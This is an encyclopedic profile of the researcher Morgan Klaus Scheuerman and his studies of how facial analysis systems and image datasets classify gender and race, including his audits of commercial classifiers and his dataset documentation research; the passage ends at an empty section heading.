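# Morgan Klaus Scheuerman: career and research from CU Boulder to Sony AI

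## Education and first research, to 2018

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman is an American researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems, shape their design and are affected by them. He mainly studies how AI systems, especially those that interpret images, define and record gender, race and other parts of a person's identity. He is a research scientist on the AI ethics team at Sony AI.

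Scheuerman grew up in Maryland and earned a bachelor's degree in communication and media studies, with a minor in gender studies, at Goucher College, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's profile *Morgan Scheuerman*. He then studied human-centered computing at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), where his master's thesis is dated 2018. He earned his doctorate in information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he worked with Jed Brubaker, head of the Identity Lab, and was later a postdoctoral researcher. Sony AI's profile *Morgan Klaus Scheuerman* also lists a 2021 Microsoft PhD fellowship for work on identity characteristics in AI. The business directory The Org, in its entry *Morgan Klaus Scheuerman*, lists his start date at Sony AI as April 2024.

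### Basic terms

Facial analysis software detects faces in images and infers things such as identity, age or gender. The part that assigns a gender category to a face is called gender classification. Scheuerman's early papers use the term automatic gender recognition (AGR), which also covers systems that work from a voice or a body.

Gender recognition software commonly works by comparing a face with known examples, as Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) explain in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*. For example, a camera inside an advertising screen might photograph a woman with short hair and a heavy jaw. The software finds her face, extracts features such as facial hair, and compares them with the features of stored faces whose gender someone has already recorded. If her features are closer to those of the faces recorded as male, the program returns "male" and the screen shows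 her an advertisement for men's razors. She never sees the label and cannot correct it. A program that can return only "male" or "female" is always wrong about a non-binary person, whose gender is not exclusively man or woman, however good its training images are.

Positionality is the way a person's social position and experience shape what they notice and how they judge it. It matters in the example because the recorded genders of the stored faces often come from people who labeled photographs by eye. Someone who has never met a non-binary person may sort every face into men and women without noticing that this was a choice. The concept becomes central in Scheuerman's later studies of the people who build and label datasets.

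### Studies with blind people, 2017

Before he published on gender, Scheuerman joined a team at UMBC that studied technology for blind people and included Stacy Branham and Amy Hurst. In *Learning the Language*, a short paper for CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, Scheuerman, Easley and colleagues (2017) argued for studying written directions as a basis for designing navigation aids.

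The larger study that year also began with navigation aids, which mostly detected routes, landmarks and building features. In *Is Someone There?*, on which Scheuerman was the fourth of six authors, Branham, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2017) asked what blind pedestrians would like to know about the other people on their path. The team surveyed 58 blind and low-vision people, aged 10 to 57, and then interviewed ten blind adults by phone for 60 to 90 minutes each. The survey framed the question around facial recognition because some blind people already used it. Of the 58 respondents, 28 had tried photography apps that report whether a face is in the frame, but only two had used software that identifies whose face it is.

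Most survey answers were about ordinary social life. Respondents wanted to recognize friends, notice a silent person in an elevator, or find a shop assistant behind a counter. Nine statements explicitly mentioned safety. Safety dominated the interviews, although the interviewers did not raise it until the end. All ten participants described times when other people had threatened their safety. One woman followed a man who sounded like railway staff until a real employee ran out to stop him. A man in a supermarket heard someone shout that a person had a gun and could not read the faces around him to judge whether the danger was real. Assistive tools could help or harm. A group of young men left one participant alone, apparently because of the participant's white cane. Another participant stopped using an app that connects blind users with sighted volunteers after a volunteer asked where she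 was and offered to come over.

The team proposed "personal safety management" as a field of research into technology that helps disabled people take an informed and active part in their own protection. According to US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited in the paper, blind people are nearly twice as likely as people without disabilities to be victims of violent crime, which makes a strong case for such research. But some of what participants wanted amounted to judging strangers. Seven survey statements asked for demographic details such as age, gender or disability, which Branham and colleagues noted are not always visible. One interviewee wanted to know about tattoos and hoodies. The study sought the views of people who would carry the device, but not of the passers-by it would describe.

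### Interviews about automatic gender recognition

Scheuerman, Branham and Foad Hamidi, also at UMBC, next interviewed trans people about gender recognition technology. The researchers used "trans" for anyone whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth, including non-binary people. Research on gender recognition dates back to at least the early 1990s, and nearly all of it had dealt with accuracy. Where it considered trans people, it treated their faces as a technical difficulty. The first dataset of trans faces for facial recognition came from videos that trans people had posted online, which were collected without their knowledge or consent. Some papers in this area described gender transition as "face disguise". Hamidi and colleagues knew of no study that had consulted trans people.

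The researchers recruited 13 participants, three of whom worked in technology, through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centers. The phone interviews averaged about 85 minutes. In each, the researchers described uses of AGR in marketing, security and robotics that they had chosen because none was plainly good or bad. They asked participants to imagine a system getting their gender right and getting it wrong, then read the transcripts for recurring themes.

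All 13 participants had serious concerns. Some doubted that the software could be accurate, since makeup, hormones and surgery change a person's appearance while wrists and rib cages stay the same. Five rejected the idea behind it because they saw gender as an inner identity that no set of outward features reveals. One technologist said that "the very premise is flawed" and that adding more categories would not fix it. Better training images may reduce the inaccuracies that some participants expected, but if two people with similar features can have different genders, no number of images will let a program tell their genders apart.

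The interviewers also asked whether being misgendered (having one's gender misidentified) by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Seven participants thought it would be worse, three the same and three better. Those who expected it to be worse said that they could correct a person, or that a computer's judgment would seem objective. One trans man said a "more precise mathematical analysis" would make the mistake hurt more. A participant who thought it would be better said she would just think the machine was stupid and blame its designers. The paper's discussion relies on the majority view, that automatic misgendering does a distinct harm. Seven out of 13 is weak support for that view, and the participants were only predicting their reactions, since none had experienced being gendered by AGR in the study.

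None of them could name a benefit to users, whereas some of the blind people surveyed a year earlier had asked for this kind of detail about others. Each study included only one of the two groups, so neither shows how to weigh a blind pedestrian's wish to know against a stranger's wish not to be classified.

Many of the fears were about deliberate misuse. Participants imagined detectors at restroom doors, or a government using the software to keep trans people out of public employment. Several objected that automatic gender recognition (AGR) works without consent, and one recalled an electronic billboard that crashed and revealed it had been running a program to guess the age and gender of passers-by. All 13 participants thought someone could use the technology to discriminate.

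Hamidi and colleagues advised designers to leave gender out of systems that do not need it, but did not call for a ban. Where a system does need it, designers should tell people that the system will gender them, explain how, and let them decline. People should also be able to state their gender in their own words and change it later. The researchers cited Facebook, which at the time let users customize the gender on their profiles but chose advertisements by the male or female option they had picked at registration. They also advised designers to include people of varied genders in their data and teams, without scraping trans people's images. The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI in April 2018, and Scientific American carried an article in which the researchers explained its concerns to a general audience.

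### Safety and harm online

The companion paper, *Safe Spaces and Safe Places* (Scheuerman, Branham and Hamidi, 2018), came out that November with Scheuerman as first author. It examined how trans people use technology to find safety and how technology exposes them to harm. The team defined safety as freedom from emotional, physical and social harm. They chose 12 people, aged 19 to 66, from 40 replies to a recruitment survey, aiming for variety in gender and race. Scheuerman led every interview. The team interviewed by phone partly because participants might fear being misgendered face to face.

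The participant tables in the two 2018 papers match almost line for line in gender, pronouns and race, so the samples very probably overlap. The papers therefore look more like two parts of one set of interviews than independent confirmations of each other. Scheuerman's master's thesis, *Exploring Transgender Individuals' Experiences of Safety with Technology* (2018), brings both investigations together.

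Eight of the 12 participants said they regularly felt unsafe offline. The internet had given many of them company and words for who they were. A woman in her sixties remembered when the only information came from abnormal psychology books and advertisements at the back of pornographic magazines. Participants also used technology to protect themselves in the street, by checking transit times to shorten a wait, sharing their location with friends, or putting on headphones to shut out abuse. In an example of positionality, one trans woman judged herself safer than a black trans woman or a sex worker because she was light-skinned and from a middle-class family.

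The same tools also let hostile people find them. The paper sorts the resulting harm along three lines:

- Outsider harm comes from people outside a participant's social circle or the trans population, and insider harm from within circles that should be safe. Trolls attached hostile posts to the hashtags that trans people use to find each other. Other trans people told a non-binary participant that being non-binary was not real.
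- Targeted harm is aimed at the participant, as when strangers invaded chat servers that one of them advertised. Incidental harm is abuse that a participant merely comes across. Facebook's autoplay feature showed one a video of a trans woman being beaten to death.
- Individual harm falls on one person, such as the woman who found her name on a stranger's online list of trans people. Collective harm falls on a community. Users of the forum 4chan catalogued low-cost art and living spaces and reported them to officials on the pretext of fire safety, and two participants said that the campaign against their city's space had left many trans people homeless.

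One event can fall under several of these headings. Incidental harm was more common than targeted harm, and it changed how some participants used a site. One stopped looking for information about trans identity on Reddit, and another cut back their use of Facebook to messaging friends and finding events. The insider cases matter because earlier research had tended to picture LGBTQ people as a united group harmed by outsiders. Scheuerman and colleagues warned that their own scheme might invalidate the feelings of people whose experience it did not fit, a problem with fixed categories that had also come up in the AGR interviews.

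To explain why the harm recurs, the paper uses a distinction from the HCI scholars Steve Harrison and Paul Dourish. A "space" is the structure people act within, and a "place" is what they make of it through their behavior and shared meanings. The paper argues that designers share responsibility with badly behaved users when safe spaces fail, because the structures designers build give some people more freedom to move and act than others. The autoplay video supports this well, since a platform setting showed it to someone who had not looked for it. The 4chan campaign supports it less directly, because the forum provided anonymity but its users did the organizing. The paper also cites Facebook's training documents for moderators, as reported by the *New York Times*. They classified a demeaning statement about black people as hate speech, but not the same statement about poor black people,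 so adding a second disadvantage removed the protection.

The paper recommends that designers examine how their platforms enable abuse, not only how individual abusers behave, and that designers who are not trans draw on trans people's knowledge of gender. All 12 participants had attended or were attending college, which limits how far the findings apply to poorer or less educated trans people.

### Questions he took to Boulder

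The AGR interviews had recorded what people expected of systems that had not classified them. It was still unclear how commercial systems treated trans and non-binary people, and Scheuerman took up that question first. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2019 evaluation of gender classification in commercial services on its page *Morgan Klaus Scheuerman*.

Other questions came almost directly from the technologists among the 13. One had worked with facial recognition in a laboratory and wanted to know who decided which features counted as masculine or feminine: "Who's making those decisions?" Another said the problem lay in where the pictures came from, how people identified them and which labels were available. A 2020 paper on race and gender in image databases examined labels, and a 2024 paper returned to the people making the decisions, examining how tech workers shape identity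 categories.

Scheuerman also continued to study safety. Pinter, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2020) interviewed 15 trans and non-binary people about coming out on social media. They found that participants managed what they disclosed, and to whom, to get support while limiting the consequences. Visibility could bring recognition, but it could also put people at risk if they did not meet a community's expectations. In the 2018 interviews, one trans man had said that when a form offered only "male" and "female" he did not know whether he could trust the rest of the site. Scheuerman's doctoral work included a study of gender questions on web forms, published in 2021.

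## Doctoral research on gender and race in facial analysis

Scheuerman joined Jed Brubaker's Identity Lab at Boulder. Brubaker came to the university as an assistant professor in 2015 after writing a dissertation on death and social networks, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Much of his research concerns people whose lives no longer match what software has on record, such as someone whose feed keeps showing an ex-partner.

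The lab also studies systems that sort people by age, gender, race or sexuality. According to its CU Boulder page, *Identity + Algorithms*, these characteristics are complex and can change, and simple categories can put marginalized people at risk. Scheuerman and Brubaker applied this idea to gender in a 2018 workshop paper, *Gender is not a Boolean* (a Boolean is a variable with only two possible values). They then examined products that companies were already selling.

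### Ten commercial services

Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Brubaker studied online image analysis services in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). Developers send photographs to these services and get back data they can use in apps for advertising, dating or security, so one company's way of recording gender can spread to many other products.

The team reviewed several dozen services and chose ten that described human faces or bodies and had a public demonstration. They read the documentation and submitted stock photographs to see what data each service returned. Eight of the ten returned a gender. Seven used "male" and "female" or the initials, while the American company Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine" under the heading "gender appearance". None of the eight had a third option. The other two, Google and the Bulgarian company Imagga, had no gender classifier.

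Five of the eight services also returned a probability score, meant to show how likely the answer was to be right. The score for the chosen gender never fell below 0.5, because when two probabilities add to 1, the larger is at least half. Clarifai's service scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. The other three services, including Microsoft's, gave no score, so a developer could not tell a near tie like this from a confident answer.

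Some services had a separate image labeling feature, which lists whatever the software detects in a picture. Labels do not exclude each other, so one photograph could receive both "boy" and "daughter". The two features could also score the same image differently within one service. Amazon's service gave one image a score of 0.612 for the label "female" and 0.992 for the gender classification "female".

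### Tests on Instagram photographs

For the second part of the study, the team tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but included Google's only in the analysis of labels. The team left out the Chinese service Face++ because its owner kept the right to use submitted photographs for its own research and products.

The researchers asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for gender terms and chose seven hashtags from the answers: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. They collected public Instagram posts and kept photographs with a single clear face, at least three-quarters visible. This gave them 350 photographs per hashtag, or 2,450 in all.

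This method fits poorly with the 2018 paper on gender recognition, in which Scheuerman and his co-authors advised designers not to scrape trans people's images. The 2019 team argued that no suitable dataset existed and that the benefits outweighed the risks. They stored no usernames and destroyed the photographs after the analysis.

They measured accuracy by the true positive rate, the share of a group's photographs that a service classified correctly. They counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and "male" as correct for #man and #transman. Amazon's service, for example, classified 216 of the 350 #transman photographs as male, a rate of 61.7%.

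| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

Average accuracy for #transman was (61.7 + 76.0 + 71.4 + 72.8) ÷ 4 = 70.5%, so the services got about three in ten of these photographs wrong, compared with about one in forty for #man.

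In the paper's text, Microsoft is the most accurate service on #transman, but the table shows that Clarifai was. The table also lists only 100 #woman photographs for Microsoft instead of 350. Neither error affects the main result, since every service did worse on both trans groups than on #man and #woman.

CU Boulder's press article *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* overstated the errors by saying that the systems misclassify transgender people more than a third of the time. Only Amazon's error rate for #transman was that high. Across both trans groups and all four services, the error rate was about 21%.

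The paper gives an accuracy of 0% for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The team deduced this figure from the services' two-category design rather than measuring it. Better software could raise the 70.5% accuracy for trans men, but the 0% cannot change until the services offer more gender categories. In a separate investigation by the website Jezebel, Amazon's service misgendered everyone in a set of photographs of nonbinary people.

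The researchers also compared the results with what people had written under their photographs. One genderqueer person had asked in capital letters not to be called "she", and every service classified the person as female. A trans woman had complained that someone in a shop called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready, and three of the services misgendered her too. Scheuerman and colleagues noted that a correct result might comfort some trans people. But none of these users received the results, so the study could not measure whether correct results comforted them or wrong ones harmed them.

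### Whether better training data would help

The researchers could not inspect the images companies used to train their software. They inferred from the error rates that those images probably included few trans people, and that the faces labeled male varied less than those labeled female. If so, more varied training images should improve the results for trans men and women.

Even so, Scheuerman and colleagues argued that more diverse data "will not address this bias". A company decides that its product will report gender, and that gender has two values, before it trains the software, so adding images changes neither decision. Adding a gender category would still assume that gender is visible in a face, which five of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had rejected.

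The paper describes the consequences using two terms from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification systems. "Residual" categories are those for which a system has no place. "Torque" is the strain on people whose lives do not fit the categories that others apply to them.

The argument is conclusive for non-binary people. It is weaker for trans men and women, because the team's explanation of their results implies that better data would help. For them, the stronger objection is the risk of collecting that data. A program meant to reduce bias against women in hiring, for instance, would need a record of which applicants are women. To check that it also treated trans women fairly, someone would have to mark them as trans. That could reveal something they wanted to keep private and help a hostile employer reject them.

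The team recommended that companies consider dropping gender classification and label visible features such as "beard" or "makeup" instead. They noted that a cosmetics advertiser would learn more from knowing who wears makeup than who is female. For products that do need gender, they repeated the 2018 advice to let people state their own and added that designers should keep seeking their consent. They also wanted lawmakers to hold companies accountable for how customers use these services and to restrict classification without consent, for example by banning the use of gender in advertising that relies on facial analysis.

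Feature labels would solve only part of the problem. The existing ones were often gendered. IBM's included "women's shorts", and services described women as "actress" or "starlet" but rarely used male equivalents. Even if a company stopped guessing gender, a customer who received the label "beard" could still conclude that the person was a man.

### Objections and later changes

Some critics thought the software was detecting sex rather than gender identity. The College Fix, an American campus news site, argued in *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* that such systems detect sex from the structure of the face, and that nobody can necessarily see an inner identity. Scheuerman and his co-authors agreed with the second point, and for that reason doubted the whole task of classifying gender from faces.

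The services classified 70.5% of the #transman photographs as male and 87.3% of the #transwoman photographs as female, which counts against the first point. If they detected the sex assigned at birth, they should have classified most trans men as female and most trans women as male. The software seems to respond to appearance, which hormones, hair and clothing can change. According to CU Boulder, half the services classified Scheuerman, a man with long hair, as female when he submitted his own photograph.

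The think tank ITIF (2019) criticized a similar audit of gender classifiers for ignoring confidence scores. The same criticism applies here, since the true positive rate counts a barely favored answer the same as a near-certain one. Developers might avoid some mistakes by discarding low-scoring answers, but Microsoft's service gave no score for gender, and Clarifai's misclassified one woman in a leather jacket with a score of 0.951. For non-binary people, a stricter threshold could at best withhold the answer.

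The hashtags are a more serious weakness. The team used them as ground truth, the correct answers for scoring the software, but many posts carried two or more of the hashtags. A trans man may use #man, and someone who uses #transman may also be non-binary. The press article described the #man and #woman groups as cisgender (not trans), an assumption Scheuerman and colleagues had warned against. People who post under a trans hashtag may also look different, on average, from trans people who do not.

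With 350 photographs per group, chance could shift a rate near 70% by about five percentage points either way. This makes the ranking of services on #transman uncertain, but the 27-point gap between #man and #transman is far too large to be due to chance. The team did not test for skin tone, although earlier research had found that gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

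Google later removed gender labels from its image analysis service, acknowledging the problem of inferring gender from appearance. Amazon's service still makes binary gender predictions. In its documentation, Amazon tells developers not to use them to determine a person's gender identity, and warns that a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings might be classified as female. It recommends using the predictions for statistics about groups, such as the percentage of users who are female. Following this advice would prevent some harm to individuals, but the statistics would still leave out non-binary people.

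### Race and gender in image databases

Because Scheuerman couldn't access companies' training data, he studied databases that researchers share. For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues searched two large computing libraries and narrowed the results to 277 recent papers on facial analysis. These papers mentioned 160 databases, and the team studied 92 of them that contained images of people. They read each database's documentation to learn how its creators defined race and gender and who applied the labels.

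Thirty-four of the databases had no information about race or gender. Another 25 described only the overall makeup of the collection, such as the percentage of women. The remaining 33 labeled every image by gender, and 15 of those also labeled every image by race. Only six of the 15 described how they had labeled race, and only four of the 33 did so for gender. Only two gave a source for their gender categories. The same creators often documented lighting and camera angles at length, though.

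Racial categories varied widely. One database used only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", terms associated with scientific racism. Its creators wrote that these covered all the major races in the world. The creators of a third, MORPH, found 33 people whose race was recorded inconsistently. They settled these cases by majority, by looking at the pictures and agreeing among themselves, or by entering "Other".

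Gender labels varied less, since nearly every database used two categories. PubFig, unusually, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female" or "attractive man".

The two best-documented databases were IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built to test gender classifiers on different skin types. The documentation for both explained their categories and labeling. Both databases still used "male" and "female", which their documentation acknowledged as a limitation.

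Scheuerman and colleagues doubted that a universal standard for race or gender was possible or even desirable, because the meaning of both depends on place and period. They instead asked database creators to explain their choices and positionality, including their expertise and who had done the labeling, but did not want to force anyone to disclose a sensitive identity. In their own statement, they noted that one author was Black and three were white, each had a different gender, and all were based in the United States.

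Leaving race and gender out altogether would not be safe either, because researchers need such labels to check whether software works equally well for everyone. But the same labels can help a government track a minority, and the paper cites China's use of facial analysis on Uyghurs. The team suggested, among other things, limiting how others may use a database. The Iranian Face Database, for example, already barred researchers from publishing its photographs of women.

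Many database creators built their collections to match faces to individuals, which does not require race or gender labels, so a missing explanation does not prove they were careless. But other people reuse these collections for different purposes. For example, researchers later added gender labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild, which originally had none. The study covered databases that appear in academic papers, so it cannot confirm what the companies in the 2019 study had used.

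Both papers won Best Paper awards at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. *How Computers See Gender* won in 2019 (CU Boulder, 2019). The lab's page lists the later paper as an honorable mention, but the conference's own list includes it among the Best Papers, which are limited to the top 1% (CSCW, *Lasting Impact Award*, 2020). Scheuerman won again in 2021 with *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (CSCW, *Awards & Recognitions*).

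### Public positions on facial recognition

Scheuerman had taken a public position before either paper appeared. On April 3, 2019, a group of AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling its Rekognition software to police until laws and oversight were in place. The group had 26 members, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, according to The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019). Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* identifies Scheuerman as a signatory.

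The dispute began with an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who found that Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time. Amazon called the research misleading. The company replied that facial analysis, which describes a face, is separate from facial recognition, which matches a face to a person, according to its commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. The letter's signatories rejected Amazon's response, criticized the binary gender categories, and warned that people may trust automated decisions too much, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

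Amazon's distinction is technically sound, and it also applies to Scheuerman's research. An error rate for gender classification does not measure how often police software will match a face to the wrong suspect. Scheuerman's comments to Quartz did not depend on a link between the two error rates. He said that others could use cloud services maliciously without the supplier knowing, and that Amazon was large enough to shape norms across the field.

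He also told CU Boulder that travelers could have trouble getting through airport security if software assigned them a gender that didn't match their documents, though the 2019 study did not test any airport system. In a later CU Boulder profile, he said that US laws against discrimination covered work, housing and advertising, but that none dealt specifically with discrimination built into algorithms.

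Scheuerman then served on a Colorado task force created to examine how state and local agencies use facial recognition and to recommend how far the state should allow it. Scheuerman held the seat for communities that the technology disproportionately affects, alongside legislators, police, civil liberties advocates and a representative of the security industry. The law that created the task force, signed in June 2022, also requires government agencies to give notice before they adopt facial recognition and to specify its purpose, according to Plural Policy's *SB 22-113* (2022).

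The Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services met three times between November 2022 and December 2023 and heard presentations on police use, schools and deepfakes. It reported in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that it had made no findings or recommendations. Scheuerman attended the May 2023 meeting, which lasted just over an hour, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Staff Summary of Meeting* (2023).

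In May 2024, a legislative committee narrowly passed a bill to enlarge the task force from 15 to 17 members, adding an expert in generative AI. Colorado Politics' *Colorado legislation to expand size, scope of facial recognition task force* (2024) reported that some people thought the bill made the group's scope too broad, while others thought it left out important industries.

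## Dataset studies with Google and Microsoft researchers, 2020 to 2023

### Industry roles and the Microsoft fellowship

Scheuerman also worked at technology companies as a doctoral student. A July 2020 paper lists him under Google Research, and he did the work for an October 2021 paper while he was there, according to a footnote in it. He had finished stints at Google and Facebook by May 2021, according to CU Boulder's *How computers see us* (2021). The Org also lists, without dates, positions at Microsoft and a research consultancy at the streaming service Twitch. He was a finalist for a student fellowship in app well-being and safety that Facebook (2021) announced in April.

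His Microsoft fellowship that year covered two years of his doctorate and gave him the chance to work with the company's researchers. Microsoft chose ten students from more than 1,000 applicants. By then Scheuerman had published criticism of Microsoft's gender classifier and of the racial categories in its MS-Celeb-1M database.

### A plan for studying benchmark datasets

At Google, Scheuerman was on the Genealogies of Data team, which included the computer scientist Emily Denton and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The team studied benchmark datasets, which are shared collections of data, such as images, that researchers use to compare the accuracy of AI systems.

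Denton, Hanna and colleagues argued in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) that benchmarks are a kind of infrastructure, because other work depends on them and people who use them every day stop noticing them. Once a benchmark becomes standard, researchers treat a higher score on it as progress, and few ask who chose its categories or why. The team compared benchmarks to the fruit fly, which biologists study partly because it is cheap and easy to handle, at the risk of missing whatever is more complicated.

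The team proposed a "genealogy" of these datasets, using a method from the philosopher Michel Foucault that traces how practices now taken for granted came about. They wanted to learn how dataset creators explain their decisions, under what circumstances the major benchmarks were built, why some became authoritative, and how people collect and label data today. They planned to read documentation, interview creators and workers, analyze citations, and observe laboratories.

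Much research on unfair AI had looked at which groups were missing from the data. Denton and colleagues thought this useful but incomplete, and warned that collecting more images of people who are already heavily surveilled could harm them further. They wanted to study the people who make datasets instead of the people pictured in them. They also wanted outsiders to be able to challenge and change datasets, because inspecting a dataset achieves little if nobody can alter it. The paper is a short workshop proposal and reports no results.

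### What dataset creators write about their work

The team first took up the question about creators' explanations. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna studied the documentation of computer vision datasets, which are collections of images or videos, usually labeled, for training or testing systems that interpret them.

They started with 50,694 computer vision papers from the publisher IEEE. They used the papers' keywords to list tasks such as face recognition and pedestrian detection, then sampled papers on each task to see which datasets researchers used. They added other datasets they came across and some from the 2020 study of face databases, and reported a total of 487. The figures they give for the parts add up to 752. They do not explain the discrepancy, but it does not change the counts from their sample.

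For closer study they chose the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations and 100 others, keeping the corpus's proportions of face, body and other datasets. They read one publication for each dataset and a second for ImageNet, an especially influential collection, for a total of 114 publications dating from 1994 to 2020.

The researchers coded each publication by recording the same 95 kinds of information, such as who labeled the images. They also marked passages in which dataset creators praised their data, for example as "accurate" or "unbiased", and grouped these passages into themes. Scheuerman did most of the coding. The team did not calculate how often coders agreed, but each member checked five datasets coded by each of the others, and they discussed any differences.

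| What the documentation included | Count |
|---|---|
| A new algorithm alongside the dataset | 97 of 114 publications |
| Use of human annotators (people who label data) | 63 of 114 publications |
| Demographic details of the annotators | 5 of those 63 |
| Whether the annotators received payment | 4 of those 63 |
| Review by an ethics board | 5 of 100 datasets with human subjects |
| Any consideration of privacy | 5 of 100 datasets with human subjects |

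On average, 41% of a publication's paragraphs described the dataset, but most publications were either almost entirely about the dataset or barely described it.

Scheuerman and his co-authors concluded that the field favors four values at the expense of four others.

**Efficiency over care.** Creators often presented speed and low cost as achievements. One team reported building its dataset for less than $250 with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The creators of a plastic surgery database found that privacy concerns made before-and-after photographs hard to obtain, so they took some from the web. By contrast, the creators of CAFE, a collection of children's facial expressions, obtained parents' consent and went through ethics review.

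**Universality over context.** The creators of one collection of web photographs called their age estimator "universal" because internet images are so diverse, but they did not establish that their images covered every population someone might use it on. Scheuerman and colleagues preferred datasets with a stated setting, such as a collection of fish images meant for use in fisheries.

**Impartiality over positionality.** The creators of PASCAL VOC, a widely used object recognition dataset, described its photographs as "unbiased" because the people who took them were not computer vision researchers. This removes one source of bias, but the photographers still decided what was worth photographing. Labels also depend on who assigns them. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts in which annotators familiar with gang activity gave significantly different labels from those who were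 not. They wanted dataset creators to report annotators' backgrounds, as the creators of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark did by stating that their labels came from a surgical dermatologist.

**Model work over data work.** Dataset creators put designing algorithms ("model work") ahead of collecting, describing and maintaining data ("data work"). They seldom published a dataset without a new algorithm, and many did not maintain the data afterwards. Of the 69 web addresses printed in the publications, only 46 still worked. When a link breaks, new people can't check the labels, but those who have already downloaded the images can keep using them. Only CAFE was in an institutional repository, which is more likely to last than a laboratory's website.

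The researchers recommended paying annotators fairly, designing datasets for particular settings, describing the people who make them and storing the data somewhere permanent. They also asked conferences to accept papers only about data, because individual creators have little reason to spend time on work they cannot publish.

### How far documentation reveals values

The counts are better evidence of what creators report than of what they care about. Only four of the 63 publications stated whether annotators were paid. But 23 used outside workers, mostly from Mechanical Turk, where payment is normal, so many of the creators who did not mention payment had probably paid. Similarly, a team could have gone through ethics review and left it out of a paper with a strict page limit.

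An author may also write a statement on social impact only because a conference requires it, as the machine learning conference NeurIPS began to do in 2020. If reviewers reward new algorithms, a paper full of algorithms may reflect the reviewers' values more than the author's. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledged these institutional pressures, which fit their claim about a discipline's values better than any claim about individuals.

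They also acknowledged that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently, but considered their outside perspective a strength. It probably helped them notice assumptions that insiders take for granted, but it did not let them determine whether a creator had dismissed a concern or just not written about it. The interviews proposed in 2020 could have helped them find out. Passages in which creators explain a choice are more revealing than omissions. The plastic surgery team, for instance, knew about people's privacy concerns and used web images anyway.

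The median dataset in the sample dates from 2011, so the study mostly describes practices from before the recent debate about AI ethics. The team published its codebook and coded data, which lets others check its judgments or repeat the study with newer datasets.

### Gender classification and colonial history

Scheuerman, Madeleine Pape (University of Lausanne) and Hanna argued in *Auto-essentialization* (2021) that software that infers gender from faces continues a colonial practice of classifying people by their bodies. Their term "auto-essentialization" means using automated technology to reassert the idea, established under colonial rule, that groups such as men and women differ in some fixed, inborn essence.

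Some of their evidence concerns the division of people into two genders. British officials in India used criminal law to try to cause the gradual "extinction" of hijras, whom they considered deviant in gender. European scientists treated a sharp physical difference between men and women as a mark of racial superiority. The physician Havelock Ellis claimed that white women's broad hips were typical of the "highest" races.

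The rest of the historical evidence mainly concerns race and the face. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso used measurements of skulls to argue that some people were born criminals and that northern European men were the most advanced. Belgian scientists measured the heads and features of Rwandans and ranked Tutsi above Hutu. In 1933 the colonial authorities began issuing identity cards that recorded ethnicity, and killers used these cards to identify victims in the 1994 genocide.

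Scheuerman and colleagues saw the same thinking in current products. Giggle, a social network for women, used facial analysis to keep out anyone the software did not recognize as a woman. Its creators acknowledged that trans girls would have trouble getting verified. They also cited a spoken-word piece by Joy Buolamwini, in which Amazon's software labeled a photograph of the Black journalist Ida B. Wells as male with 92.9% certainty.

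The Rwandan case strongly supports caution about recording identity, because it shows that a category can remain dangerous long after the government that imposed it has gone. It does not show that gender classification software descends from colonial science. Scheuerman and colleagues noted that scientists looking for a biological basis for two sexes had mostly examined parts of the body other than the face. They argued that those scientists made the search for binary sex respectable, and that race science did the same for reading faces. Their account of how the two ideas came together is plausible, but the examples show resemblance more than influence.

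Early developers of gender classifiers gave a different justification. The team that built SexNet, one of the first, in 1991 started from people's ability to tell men from women by their faces. IBM's Diversity in Faces is more closely linked to older methods. Its creators measured distances between points on the face and called this "craniofacial science", but they used the measurements to check how varied their images were, whereas colonial scientists had used such measurements to rank people.

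The paper also uses error rates to argue that faces do not divide neatly into male and female. SexNet misclassified 8.1% of faces, and human judges misclassified 11.6%. These errors are evidence against the existence of any facial feature that separates all men from all women. But a program that is right about 92% of the time must be detecting differences that are common in its images, even if not universal.

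The claim that gender classification software treats white faces as the standard depends on how well particular products work. After an audit showed high error rates for darker-skinned women, three companies released more accurate versions. Scheuerman and colleagues accepted that further improvements might separate gender classification from whiteness. That would weaken their argument about race, but not their objection that the software assumes everyone's gender is visible and binary.

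### Tracing the people in the pictures

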